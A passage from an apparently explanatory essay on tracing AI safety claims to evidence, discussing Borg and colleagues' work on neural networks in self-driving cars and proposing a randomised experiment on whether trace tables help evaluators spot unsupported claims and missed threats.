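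Some links also lead to a component that people can't inspect. Markus Borg and two colleagues describe this problem for self-driving cars in the 2017 papers edited by Antoniol and colleagues. If a car has to stop for pedestrians, the link from that requirement may end at a neural network, often with hundreds of millions of parameters. Engineers can't review such a network as they would review code, and they can't test it exhaustively. Borg and his colleagues consider three places where the link could end instead:

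- a "safety cage" around the network;
- a model of the network that people can interpret;
- the examples that engineers used to train and test it.

For the invoice assistant, the counterpart of a safety cage is a rule in the payment software against paying without an approved purchase order. Engineers can read and test that rule like any other code, so a link to it is about as easy to check as the links in the software experiments. But a link to the 200 test attempts leads only to statistical evidence about similar attacks. The software engineering findings are therefore more relevant to AI systems whose safety depends on ordinary controls than to those that rely on the model's own behaviour.

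### An experiment on safety claims

Researchers could test directly whether traceability improves safety claims by running a randomised experiment. They would give people who evaluate AI systems the same files on several invented systems, each containing a description, a threat model and a set of test results. For each system, the participants would write a safety claim to inform a stated decision and list the threats that the evidence doesn't address. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would fill in a trace table first. Both groups would have the same total time, so those who filled in the table would have less time for the claims and lists.

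The files would contain planted faults, such as:

- a threat that no test covers;
- a test that gives the simulated adversary fewer attempts than the threat model allows;
- a threshold that somebody chose after seeing the result;
- a danger that is apparent from the system's description but missing from the threat model.

Some files would have no faults, and their evidence would support a clear claim. If every file had faults, a table that only made people more pessimistic would appear to improve their judgement.

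The researchers should add a third group that spends the same time discussing the files with a colleague instead of filling in a table. This comparison would show whether the table helps more than an equal amount of extra attention. The study of New York City Cyber Command did not include one.

Experts would score the reports without knowing which group had written them. An assistant would first have to remove the tables and any wording that revealed their use. The experts would count the claims that went beyond the evidence, the threats the participant missed, and the sound claims the participant rejected. At least two experts should score every report independently, so that the researchers can measure how well the experts agree. The researchers should also preregister the scoring rules.

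The number of participants needed depends on what the researchers measure. If 50% of evaluators without a table make an unsupported claim and the table reduces this to 30%, the researchers would need a little over 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they instead count how many of ten planted threats each person misses, and the counts have a standard deviation of 2.5, about 45 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 1.5 threats. They would need fewer if everyone worked both with and without a table, but people who had used the table might keep its columns in mind when they later worked without it.

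The table might reduce unsupported claims, because an empty cell in the threshold column is hard to overlook. But people might still miss as many threats as before, because the table has no row for a threat that nobody has thought of. In that case, a firm would have reason to use trace tables to check claims but would need a different method to find threats.

Planted faults can represent only the mistakes that the researchers thought of, and participants may work differently when no real decision depends on their report. A longer study could follow real safety reports. Developers would prepare a randomly chosen subset with a trace table, and a year later outside reviewers would need to examine all the reports equally thoroughly to see which claims had turned out to be wrong. If the researchers counted only the errors that developers announced, the developers who looked hardest for errors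 would appear to have made the least accurate claims.
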